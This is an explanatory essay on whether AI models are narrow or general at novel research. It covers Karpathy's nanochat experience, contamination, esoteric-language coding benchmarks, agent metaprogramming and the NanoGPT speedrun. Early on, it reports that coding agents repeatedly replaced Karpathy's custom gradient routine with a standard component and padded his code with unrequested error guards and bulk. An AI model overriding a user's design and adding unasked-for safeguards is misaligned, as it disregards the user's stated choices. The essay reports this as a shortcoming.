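# Are generative AI models general-purpose or narrow at new research, and what does this mean for building frontier AI?

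## What does it mean to call a model general-purpose or narrow at research?

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, code or images after training on large collections of human work. Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, now write most of the routine code at the companies that build them. People disagree about how well they do research that has no precedent in their training data. A model is general-purpose at research if, across different fields and stages of research, it does new tasks about as well as tasks that resemble its training data. It is narrow at research if it does well on tasks that resemble its training data or have a checkable answer, and much worse on the rest. The difference matters for AI development because models that could do the research behind better models might speed up the creation of their own successors, a process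 called recursive self-improvement.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, made the case for narrowness in October 2025. He had just released nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small imitation of ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, put the cost of running it at about $100, for four hours on a rented machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training). The resulting model can hold a conversation of sorts. Karpathy wrote the program almost entirely by hand. He had tried coding agents a few times. These are language models that run in a loop with tools, so that they can write and execute code, read the results and continue. He found them "net unhelpful", as he put it in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of ‘Vibe Coding’ Says Vibe Coding Can’t Cut It*.

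In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel what the agents did with his code. When eight GPUs train one model, each computes its own corrections to the model's parameters, and the program then has to combine them. PyTorch, a widely used library, has a standard component for this called Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy had written his own routine instead, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They also filled the code with statements that guard against errors he was not worried about, called outdated library functions, and added bulk as if he were building a commercial product.

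He did find uses for the models. Autocomplete, which finishes a line the programmer has started, worked well for him. He let the models write part of the code that generates a report, and they helped him rewrite the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces for the model) in Rust, a programming language he hardly knew. He had a Python version of the tokenizer that he understood, and tests to check the new one against it.

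Patel remarked that this was awkward for forecasts in which AI automates AI research, since the models seemed worst at that kind of work. Karpathy agreed, saying that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before", which is what AI developers are trying to write. He gave this as one reason for his long timelines. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought artificial general intelligence was at least a decade away.

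Patel then objected that the techniques in nanochat were already in published papers, and perhaps in public code, so a model should be able to add them. Rotary position embeddings, for example, are a well-documented way of encoding the order of words. Karpathy answered that the models had some knowledge of the techniques but could not fit them into a repository with its own style, custom parts and unstated assumptions. If he is right, the agents failed to fit known methods into an unusual program, which leaves open how well they would invent a new method.

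The episode is also one expert's impression after a few attempts, and part of his complaint was that typing instructions in English is slow. It concerns the agents of autumn 2025, as *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) dates the interview to 17 October. Within about three months, according to The Decoder, Karpathy had concluded that agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In February 2026 he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison also noted that Karpathy later had an agent run hundreds of experiments on the training of nanochat itself. In May he joined Anthropic to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training, according to *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026).

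So the anecdote no longer describes agents accurately, but the argument may still hold, because an agent can improve greatly at everything and remain much better at familiar code than at new code. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, Karpathy still expected weaker gains wherever results are hard to measure.

### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

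1. Models are weaker on new code and new ideas than on familiar ones.
2. Frontier AI development, the building of the most capable models, consists largely of new code and new ideas.
3. So models speed up frontier AI development less than they speed up other software.

The first premise can be tested by experiment once "new" is defined. The second is less obvious than it sounds. A laboratory also has to clean data, start and monitor training runs, fix broken ones and build internal tools, and most of that resembles work programmers have done many times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, which would be surprising if models could write almost none of that code. But lines of code are a poor measure of ideas, because a laboratory might write a lot of routine code for very few new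 ideas.

The conclusion is only comparative, and a little arithmetic shows how much room that leaves. Suppose a share *p* of the work is familiar, models make that share *k* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

If half the work is familiar and models do that half ten times as fast, the whole goes about 1.8 times as fast, and speeding up the familiar half alone can never more than double the overall speed. If four fifths is familiar, the whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Someone could therefore accept all three steps and still expect AI development to move several times faster than it used to. The formula also assumes that the amount of new work stays the same. Faster routine work might reduce it by letting researchers try ten ideas instead of debating which one to try.

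Patel compared AI to compilers and better programming languages, which made programmers more productive without setting off an explosion. Karpathy readily agreed. He sees a continuum from code editors through search engines to agents, with people doing a bit less of the low-level work at each step. Whether agents belong on that continuum depends on how much of the new part of the work they leave to people.

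A separate claim is that improving language models step by step, and using them to do the improving, may lead away from the next breakthrough. An incremental path is a series of small improvements to an existing technology, each of which developers keep because it helps immediately. A breakthrough is a new method or concept that changes what later work builds on. The claim does not follow from the three steps, and it could be true even if they are false, since a model might greatly speed up its developers' work on an approach that eventually stops improving.

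Karpathy's recollections give evidence for both sides. He told Patel that OpenAI's early work on training systems to play games was "a misstep", though much of the field was doing the same. His own project at the time, an agent that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse, failed because it came too early. Such agents became workable only when built on top of language models, so the steady improvement of one technology made another possible. He also rebuilt a 1989 neural network using algorithms from 33 years later. This halved its error, but further gains needed more data and longer training. He concluded that everything has to improve together, which makes single breakthroughs look less decisive than they do in most histories.

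### General-purpose in the economists' sense

"General-purpose" has two meanings here, and how widely people use these models is evidence about only one of them. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) uses "general-purpose technologies" to mean technologies that many sectors use, that keep improving and that prompt further invention in those sectors. The steam engine and the electric motor are the usual examples.

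Generative AI has a good claim to be a general-purpose technology. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) assesses how widely it is used, how much it is improving and what further inventions it leads to. The US Census Bureau found that about 17 per cent of firms were using AI of some kind in March 2026. The consultancy McKinsey, whose sample leans towards large corporations, had reported 88 per cent in November 2025. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size roughly every eight months through 2024. Further inventions include the chat interface and coding agents. The OECD similarly judged that generative AI has considerable potential to qualify.

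None of these criteria requires general ability. An electric motor only turns a shaft, but it spread through the economy because many jobs need a turning shaft. A language model that could only rework familiar material might spread just as far, since most paid work consists of tasks that somebody already knows how to do.

Baily and colleagues also find suggestive evidence that generative AI is an "invention in the method of invention", a tool that makes research itself more efficient. This category is more relevant to research ability, but it also includes microscopes, which can't choose research questions. Their evidence is mostly about use: AI patents, the share of conversations with Claude that match research occupations, and companies that mention AI and research together. They report an open debate about whether the models can uncover the basic structure of a phenomenon. Some researchers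 find signs of an internal "world model", and others see a "bag of heuristics", a large stock of rules of thumb. Baily and colleagues argue that stating fundamental laws requires a model of the underlying structure.

### Where a model's abilities come from

The way models are trained gives reason to expect them to have trouble with novelty. In the first stage, pre-training, a program cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and has the model predict each next token. After every error, the program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more probable. Patel mentioned that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves the version with 70 billion parameters room to store about 0.07 bits per token. That is too little to store the text itself, so the model retains what recurs, and Karpathy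 calls the result a "hazy recollection" of the internet. By contrast, the model has direct access to all the text a user supplies with a request, much as a person does to the page in front of them.

Karpathy thinks that pre-training both stores knowledge and builds general procedures for recognising and continuing patterns. He suspects that the knowledge gets in the way of the procedures. The gradient routine fits this explanation. Many training scripts on the internet use the standard component, and together they influenced the agent more than the one unusual script it had open. Karpathy proposes removing much of the knowledge and keeping a "cognitive core" that solves problems.

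Every model has a training cut-off, the date after which nothing written entered its training data. A model cannot have memorised a result from after its cut-off, though an agent with a search tool can still look it up. The cut-off is also part of the reason models use outdated functions when they write code. The newest version of a library may be missing from the training data, and older versions have had longer to accumulate examples.

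Post-training is any training done after a model has learned to predict text. The kind that matters most for research is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Karpathy described it to Patel using a mathematics problem. The model makes hundreds of attempts, and a program compares the final answers with the correct one. Training then makes every step of the successful attempts more probable, including wrong turns that happened to precede a right answer. He considers this crude, like "sucking supervision through a straw". But unlike imitation, it doesn't require the model to have seen anyone solve the problem, so the model can learn approaches that no text contains.

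Reinforcement learning needs an automatic way to check success. In a scored task, a program does this by measuring, for instance, training time or accuracy on a test set. Open-ended research has no automatic measure of whether the question, the method or the conclusion is good. A model could therefore be narrow because it stays close to its training data or because it depends on a score, and evidence against one kind of narrowness is not evidence against the other.

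Some disagreement about agents is about what the word means. Karpathy told Patel to think of an agent as something like an employee or an intern. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted that he prefers a different definition. A model in a loop with tools can be useful without resembling an intern.

### Five degrees of novelty

A familiar task is one whose solution, or a close relative of it, was probably in the model's training data. A novel task is one whose solution was not. That second category is far too broad to argue about, because it takes in both a slightly altered homework problem and the theory of relativity. Five degrees are worth separating:

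1. An unseen instance of a known kind. The exact task is new but has many close relatives. An example is the script that trains a standard image classifier on a fresh set of photographs.
2. An unfamiliar language or setting. The solution is standard, but the model has to express it in a notation or a code base that its training data hardly covers. Moving a well-known training routine into a programming language with few users is such a task, and so is working inside nanochat with its home-made way of combining gradients.
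3. A new combination of known methods. Each ingredient has a paper behind it, and nobody has put these particular ones together. A researcher might pair a published position embedding with a published optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) and find the settings at which the two help each other.
4. A new method. The standard example is the Transformer, the network design of 2017 behind today's language models. It dropped the step-by-step reading of earlier language networks and relied on attention, a calculation that weighs each token of a text against the others.
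5. A new question. Karpathy's cognitive core suggests one: how much of its stored knowledge could a model lose and still solve problems?

The boundaries between these degrees of novelty are not sharp. Attention existed before 2017, so a strict critic could call the Transformer a new combination of existing ideas. The degrees also don't measure difficulty. A competition problem of a familiar kind can be too hard for most mathematicians, while anyone can think of a new question that isn't worth studying. The scarce skill is research judgement, the ability to choose promising questions, interpret ambiguous results and abandon failing directions.

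Novelty here is relative to the model's training data, not to the user. The models did well when Karpathy used them to write Rust, which was new to him but is common on the internet. They did badly on nanochat, a repository he knew well but that was unlike the code in their training data. These failures therefore belong to the second degree, the unfamiliar setting, or at most to the third. They are weak evidence about new methods, since a model might propose a good optimizer and still be very bad at writing it in the style of someone else's program.

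### Contamination

To say that a task is novel for a model, we have to know what was in its training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. A test may therefore be contaminated, either directly, if its answers were in the training data, or indirectly, if the ideas needed to find them were. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls the second kind "derivative" and distinguishes the two by whether keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure. In its example of derivative contamination, testers built a private clinical genomics test from published case reports, which were already on the web even though the test never leaked. The paper also lists temporal contamination, in which a model is asked to predict a discovery made before its training cut-off. For example, asking a current model to invent the Transformer would test its memory.

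*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even after the test questions are deleted from the training data, paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the problems can remain, and these may be enough to lead a model to the answer.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) uses "indirect contamination" for a different route, in which a large model memorises source documents and passes their content to a smaller model through the practice problems it writes. The paper's check for contamination is still sensible. Reinforcement learning raised the small model's scores by 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of problems that contamination could have reached, and by 5.7 points on a private set that neither route could have reached. Leaked answers would probably have raised scores more on the exposed sets than on the private one.

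Indirect contamination is a defect in an exam, but it is close to normal in research because human researchers also work from ideas that others have published. It does reduce how much novelty a success can demonstrate. If every idea behind a result was already in print, the model has shown that it can combine known methods. That is very useful to a laboratory, but still some way short of inventing a new method.

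Even a clean test needs a human baseline, because new tasks tend to be harder for people too. A lower score on them makes a model narrow only if the drop is much larger than a skilled person's would be. The overall level of the scores also matters, since a model that did equally badly at everything would show no drop but would be useless. Programming allows an unusually clean comparison because testers can set the same problem in a language that millions of people use and in one that almost nobody uses.

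## Do models program worse when the language or the problem is unfamiliar?

Models program much worse when the language or problem is unfamiliar and they get few chances to run their code. The performance of the strongest agents of early 2026 dropped much less when they could run and correct their code freely, but weaker agents with similar scores on ordinary programming tests still failed. These findings depend on tests whose makers tried to keep the answers out of the training data, which is hard to do.

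### Ways to make a test new

The simplest way to test models on unfamiliar problems is to use problems published after their training cut-off. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues did this in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. They collected problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and Project Euler, a set of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program. Both sites had published problems for a decade before the cut-off and for about two years after it. For each problem, Roberts and colleagues counted its mentions on GitHub, where programmers share code.

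Among problems published before the cut-off, GPT-4 was more likely to pass those with more copies online, even after the analysis allowed for difficulty. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count went with a 4.5 per cent rise in the odds of passing on Codeforces and a 47.8 per cent rise on Project Euler. This suggests that GPT-4 didn't work out every problem from scratch. For problems published after the cut-off, its results had no significant relation to the count, and no model solved any of the 73 later Project Euler problems. Roberts and colleagues had asked for only the final answer to the Project Euler problems, without code, and that answer is usually a single number that a model can memorise.

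Testing a model on problems published after its training cut-off keeps copies of those problems out of its training data, but the data can still contain similar ones. Contest problems mostly combine techniques that contestants have practised for years, so a new problem is usually an unseen instance of a known kind. The cut-off is also slightly inexact, since OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of later data. Newer problems could differ from older ones in ways nobody measured, although Roberts and colleagues found no significant shift in difficulty or topic. The test also has to be updated with newer problems for each model that has a later cut-off.

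A tester can instead alter a known problem. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a short puzzle about a girl with some brothers and some sisters, which asks how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is her sisters plus herself. They changed only the numbers, all of them seven or less, and ran each version 60 times on GPT-4. It was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. The models they tested reliably answered easier questions about the same families, such as how many girls there were in total, so neither the arithmetic nor the wording was the obstacle. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek R1 did better on average, but their scores still varied widely between versions.

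These are old models and the puzzle isn't a programming task, so the experiment is mainly useful for its method. The method's weakness is that a small change leaves the problem very similar to related ones, while a large change may affect its difficulty. A published template can also end up in the training data. Nezhurina and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on versions of the puzzle from before and after the model's release, and took the difference as evidence of possible leakage.

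*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) keeps the problems the same and changes the programming language. It takes contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which keeps collecting new ones and filters them by date, and sets them in twelve common languages. On problems from February to May 2025, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64.4 per cent in Python, 11.5 per cent in Go and 2.8 per cent in Rust. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 71.1 per cent in Python and 70.5 per cent in Rust, though only 54.1 per cent in Scala. A model can therefore be badly overfitted to Python, but this isn't inevitable. The test of novelty is mild, because all twelve languages have plenty of public code.

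A stronger test has to use languages with almost no public code. But people tend to avoid these languages for good reasons, so a low score may come from the language being awkward as much as from its being unfamiliar.

### Contamination and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was built without these precautions. It consists of 500 real issues from widely used Python projects, and a model resolves an issue if its code change passes a set of tests. AI developers routinely quoted their models' scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

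The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. This would raise scores, but the audit doesn't show by how much, because a model that had seen a problem may have been able to solve it anyway.

The other part concerned the tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that wrote only correct code could therefore score no more than about 84 per cent, and some of the failures blamed on the models were caused by the tests.

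The two faults can also combine. Suppose a test requires a function to have a particular name that the problem never mentions. A model that remembers the project's real fix will pass where a model that works out a different but correct fix will fail. A few extra points near the top of the scale might therefore reflect better memory. This makes SWE-bench Verified a poor guide to how models cope with new code, since its scores could be too high or too low.

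### Five languages that almost nobody uses

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses esoteric languages, which were invented as jokes, puzzles or experiments. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid of characters that the computer moves around in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Unlambda has no variables and does everything by applying functions to functions. A Shakespeare program reads like a play script, in which flattering adjectives stand for positive numbers and insulting ones for negative numbers.

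All five languages can in principle compute whatever Python can. But when Sharma and Chopra looked, GitHub had 684,596 repositories tagged as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. They also argued that no developer would train a model specifically on languages with no commercial use.

The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 in each of four difficulty tiers. The tasks include, for example, adding two integers (easy), sorting a list (medium), counting the primes up to some limit (hard) and finding the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence (extra-hard). A program counts as correct only if it passes all six tests for its problem. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each missed one problem per language. These results are consistent with the 85 to 95 per cent that leading models score on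 ordinary Python benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP.

Sharma and Chopra then tried these four models and o4-mini in the esoteric languages, with five ways of prompting:

- Zero-shot: the model got the documentation and the problem, and wrote one program.
- Few-shot: it also got three solved examples.
- Self-scaffolding: it saw the output and errors of its program and could revise it up to five times.
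- Textual self-scaffolding: a second copy of the model criticised the failed program in words, also for up to five rounds.
- ReAct: one copy planned the algorithm, another wrote the code, and another analysed the failures.

Scores fell to between 0 and 11 per cent. GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving nine of 80 problems in Befunge-98 with self-scaffolding. It solved at most five in Brainfuck. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, or any problem above the easy tier in the other four languages. Giving models three solved examples raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. Adding a critic doubled the number of calls to the model but did not improve scores beyond those achieved with raw error messages.

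In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that ran but gave wrong answers. In the other three languages, 70 to 100 per cent of its programs failed before running because they broke the language's syntax rules. Sharma and Chopra connect this difference to the amount of public code in each language, since a model can learn syntax from a little code but not from almost none.

The paper's repository counts fit this explanation poorly. Befunge-98 had 86 repositories and Whitespace had 125, yet models did best in Befunge-98 and worst in Whitespace. The design of the languages seems to matter too. Befunge-98 has a command that reads a whole number. A Whitespace program fails if the model adds even one visible character, and GPT-5.4 tended to add several.

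The few-shot results for Whitespace are also odd. The appendix lists the three examples as printing "Hello World", adding two integers and summing the numbers from 1 to *N*, all of which are problems in the benchmark. If those solutions were in the prompt, the models could have scored three out of 80 by copying them, but they scored zero. That score probably reflects difficulty outputting invisible characters more than difficulty programming. Sharma and Chopra also didn't measure how people would do. One of them solved most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter (the program that runs the code), so the tasks are possible, but we don't know how many a typical programmer would solve.

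### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck

One of the easy problems is to read two integers from a line and print their sum. In Python this takes one line:

`print(sum(map(int, input().split())))`

A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each of which holds a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, and `+` and `-` change the current cell by one. A comma reads one character into the cell and a full stop prints one. Anything between `[` and `]` repeats until the current cell is zero. A natural first attempt is this:

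`,>,[<+>-]<.`

The program reads one character into the first cell and another into the second, adds the second number to the first by moving it over one unit at a time, and prints the result. Sharma and Chopra reproduce the work of a model that began with exactly this program.

When the input is "5 7", the first comma reads the character "5", which computers store as the number 53. The second comma reads the space after it, which is stored as 32. The sum is 85, the code for "U", so the program prints "U".

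Suppose the programmer fixes that by skipping the space and subtracting 48 from each character, because the digits 0 to 9 have the codes 48 to 57. The sum is now correctly 12, but adding 48 back to print it gives 60, the code for "<". No single character represents twelve, so the program has to split 12 into a 1 and a 2, but Brainfuck has no division command. The tests also include −50 plus −25, which requires handling minus signs, and 999 plus 1, whose sum doesn't fit in one cell. The program therefore needs a cell for each digit and a way to carry from one to the next.

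A schoolchild could do this arithmetic, but the program is hard to write because nothing in it has a name. The programmer has to remember which cell holds the carry and where the current position is, which Python would keep track of automatically. One `>` too many makes everything after it act on the wrong cell.

### Agents that write a program to write the program

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested agents on the same problems, but left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems for a language in one session, with its own folder of files, a page of notes on the language and an interpreter it could run without limit. It could submit up to three programs per problem, and it learned only how many of the six hidden tests each program passed.

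Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a Brainfuck program by hand to add two integers. It was 1,884 characters long and failed. The agent then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests. In Python, the agent could name memory cells and use one routine to generate the same correct commands for every carry.

As agents, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 relied on metaprogramming (writing programs that write programs) in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 without being told to. The table compares the percentage of problems solved in GPT-5.4's best result under the five prompting strategies with the percentage solved by agents.

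| Language | GPT-5.4, prompting only | GPT-5.4, agent | Opus 4.6, agent | Sonnet 4.6, agent | Haiku 4.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2 | 98.8 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2 | 100 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 5.0 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81.3 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 | 87.5 | 70.0 | 7.5 |

Within three months, and with the same model, the gap between Python and these languages had almost disappeared for GPT-5.4. Two of the three researchers had also built the original benchmark, so this is not an independent check, though they had no obvious reason to want their own test beaten. The researchers could not inspect the training data, and they don't claim that the languages were strictly new to the models.

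Sharma and colleagues tested how much metaprogramming contributed by forbidding it. Opus 4.6 then solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. When GPT-5.4 had to write its generators in JavaScript or Rust, it did about as well as with Python. Comparison with the earlier study suggests a breakdown for GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck: five problems with up to five revisions, 29 with an interpreter and a long session but no generator, and 79 with a generator. This breakdown is only approximate because the set-ups differ in other ways, including the notes on the language.

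There is a good case that the agents avoided the unfamiliar language rather than adapting to it. They did most of their reasoning in Python, in which they are highly proficient, and their scores fell by more than half when they couldn't use it.

But the comparison is a bit unfair to the agents. A program that translates code into Brainfuck has to get Brainfuck exactly right, and the agents' folders contained no tool for this. The agents had to find out how the language behaved, write reusable routines, and correct them by experiment. Human programmers do much the same. Hardly any of them write a processor's basic instructions by hand, because compilers produce those from more convenient languages. Someone who wants working software has little reason to care which language the agent writes in first.

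The use of metaprogramming matters for the question of narrowness because it works only when an unfamiliar task can be converted into a familiar one. Every task here could be converted, because the agents already knew how to solve each problem in Python. Metaprogramming extends what a model can do with its existing knowledge, possibly by a lot, but the result gives little evidence about problems that have no familiar counterpart.

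Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the strategy on to weaker agents. A written description made almost no difference. Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini went from five to eight. A small library of Python routines, containing no solved problems, raised them to 64 and 53. Haiku 4.5 went from four to seven. The two middling agents, then, gained little from the strategy until they were given tools for carrying it out. This matters for research too, where people often talk as if only ideas were scarce.

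Models with similar scores on familiar code can perform very differently on unfamiliar code. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 scored 79.2 and 79.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but Sonnet solved 12 problems in Brainfuck and Opus solved 64. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and averaged 11.3 per cent over the four esoteric languages, while GPT-5.4 scored 78.2 and averaged 99.7. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified may account for some of the clustering there, since they limit the maximum score to not far above these.

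### Knowing the algorithm without knowing the language

A model may fail a problem in Brainfuck because it can't work out a solution or because it can't write the solution in that language. *Syntax Without Semantics* (Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities with PyLang, a language invented for the study, so no training data contains code written in it. PyLang's grammar is easy to pick up because it looks like JavaScript, with braces and semicolons. But it has no `for` loops and no standard library, so programs need their own code to sort lists and turn text into numbers.

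The models received 352 problems, mostly from Codeforces, with the complete PyLang interpreter in the prompt, but could not run their programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 87.5 per cent of the problems in Python and 16.5 per cent in PyLang. It kept writing `for` loops and calling functions that didn't exist, although the prompt listed what was missing. Short examples of correct PyLang raised its score to 40.3 per cent. Adding a rule about a kind of indexing that PyLang does not support raised it to 58.0 per cent, still almost 30 points below its Python score.

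Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether Sonnet 4.5 had used the same algorithm in Python and PyLang. Sonnet had done so in 78.6 per cent of the cases compared, against 80.2 per cent for Python and Java, so the unfamiliar language hardly affected its choice of method. Among the problems that Sonnet solved in Python but not in PyLang, 77 per cent of the pairs used the same algorithm. Opus 4.6 agreed with a majority of human annotators on 94 per cent of a sample of 50 pairs, which is decent evidence that its judgements can be trusted here.

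Most of Sonnet 4.5's failures were therefore failures to carry out a method that it had correctly chosen. Part of the loss would probably affect people as well. A PyLang program is longer than its Python equivalent and leaves more room for mistakes, and few programmers would get it right without running it once. An agent with an interpreter could presumably find many of these mistakes, as Opus 4.6 did in Brainfuck. (The study's figures for GPT-5.4 are hard to use. It reports 78.7 per cent overall in Python, but 45.5 per cent on Codeforces and 83.1 per cent on the other problems, which average about 56.)

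Training on PyLang solutions removed most syntax errors but did not close the gap with Python. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues trained open Qwen3 models on PyLang solutions to 2,250 problems, and trained separate copies on Python solutions to the same problems. For the largest, 32-billion-parameter model, the share of PyLang programs with syntax errors fell from 77.2 to 2.5 per cent, and the share of problems solved rose from 7.4 to 47.2 per cent. The copy trained on Python solved 63.6 per cent.

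They also applied reinforcement learning, which doesn't require example solutions to imitate, to the two smaller models. The model with 8 billion parameters improved slightly in both languages, but the gap between them remained just under 19 points. They explain that this training can only strengthen correct solutions that the model already produces occasionally, and it produced fewer of them in PyLang.

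The trained models were also less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to use the same algorithm in PyLang and Python. The largest did so in about half the cases, and the smallest in about a third. Stronger models seem better at keeping the same method when the language changes.

### How long a low score lasts

Near-zero scores on unfamiliar tasks have been a poor guide to later scores. Besides the esoteric languages, the clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.50 per cent in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own method for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

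Both September scores belong to the same model, so the 37-point gap between them isn't progress over time. As with GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck, much depended on the software around the model. Anyone claiming that language models can't do some unfamiliar task should therefore check how old the models were and whether they had suitable tools.

Rising scores don't prove generality either. Once a test becomes well known, developers have a reason to train on tasks like it, and then its problems may be new to a model but are no longer of an unfamiliar kind. This can happen even with esoteric languages, because although Sharma and Chopra were right that Brainfuck has no commercial value, a good benchmark score does. Such training doesn't explain the jump in GPT-5.4's scores, since the same model produced both the low and the high ones, but it could affect the scores of later models.

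### Old algorithms in a new notation

The tests with problems of known date and altered puzzles involve the lowest degree of novelty: new problems of a familiar kind. GPT-4 had serious trouble even with these. By 2025 the best models no longer did, as GPT-OSS-120B's score of 71 per cent on recent contest problems indicates.

The esoteric languages and PyLang concern the next degree, an unfamiliar language or setting. An agent strong enough to build its own tools can overcome this if it has a full description of the language and an interpreter that reveals every mistake. But an interpreter doesn't report a violated assumption if the code still runs, and Karpathy complained that agents working on nanochat didn't respect its style and unstated assumptions. An AI laboratory has both kinds of unfamiliar code. Agents may cope well with its in-house configuration language but badly with a training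 routine that a colleague wrote in an unusual way for unstated reasons.

These experiments provide almost no evidence about whether models can devise new methods, even when the scores are very high or very low. Every problem in EsoLang-Bench has a textbook solution, and the models' Python scores show that they knew nearly all of these solutions. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can write a known method in an unfamiliar language.

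The agents used metaprogramming, which means writing code that generates other code, without being prompted to. This is the closest thing to an invention in any of these results, but programmers have done it since the first compilers, so it was at most a known technique in a new setting. Testing whether a model can come up with a better method requires a problem on which the best known method can still be improved, and a way to measure the improvement.

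## When there is a score to beat, do agents find new ideas or refine known ones?

In contests to train a small model faster, agents have beaten records by tuning known methods, by combining them, and in one case by applying a method in a place where no contestant had publicly tried it. In these contests, they have not yet produced a method that other researchers widely use. But human contestants also got most of their gains from known methods, so the fair comparison is with them.

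### The NanoGPT speedrun

Much of the evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). The loss measures how badly the model predicts web text that it hasn't trained on. At a loss of 3.28, predicting the next token is, on average, about as hard as guessing among 27 equally likely ones. The first record was 45 minutes, set by Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters.

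Contestants may change the network's design, the optimizer, the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and nearly all of the code, but not the training text. Because results vary from run to run, they have to submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target. The code of each record is public, and the next contestant normally starts from it.

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. In April METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a classification of all 77. It sorted them by where the idea came from:

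| Origin | Meaning | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | A technique or library applied directly | The Flash Attention 3 library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | A pattern of skip connections from image networks, applied to a Transformer | 3.0-fold |
| Invented | The core idea originated in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6-fold |

These factors multiply because each record shortens the previous record's time. The product of 6.7, 3.0 and 1.6 is about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, imported ideas account for a little over half of the progress and inventions for about a seventh.

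METR also graded how non-obvious each idea was, as shallow, moderate, deep or breakthrough. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast, and deep and breakthrough changes contributed a further factor of about 1.5. One record came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool for computing attention, which cut training time by 30 per cent. Another came from only lowering a cap on the model's outputs from 30 to 15. One researcher assigned the grades with help from Claude Code, so someone else might grade the ideas differently.

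The totals understate the importance of invention. The imported techniques also had to be invented, but the table counts them only as imports. The first 20 records mostly applied published research, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records were inventions. METR later estimated that an invented change took about eight times as many hours as an imported one for each 1 per cent gain in speed. A contestant who only wants a better score should therefore import techniques first and invent when there are none left to import.

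### Muon, the one breakthrough

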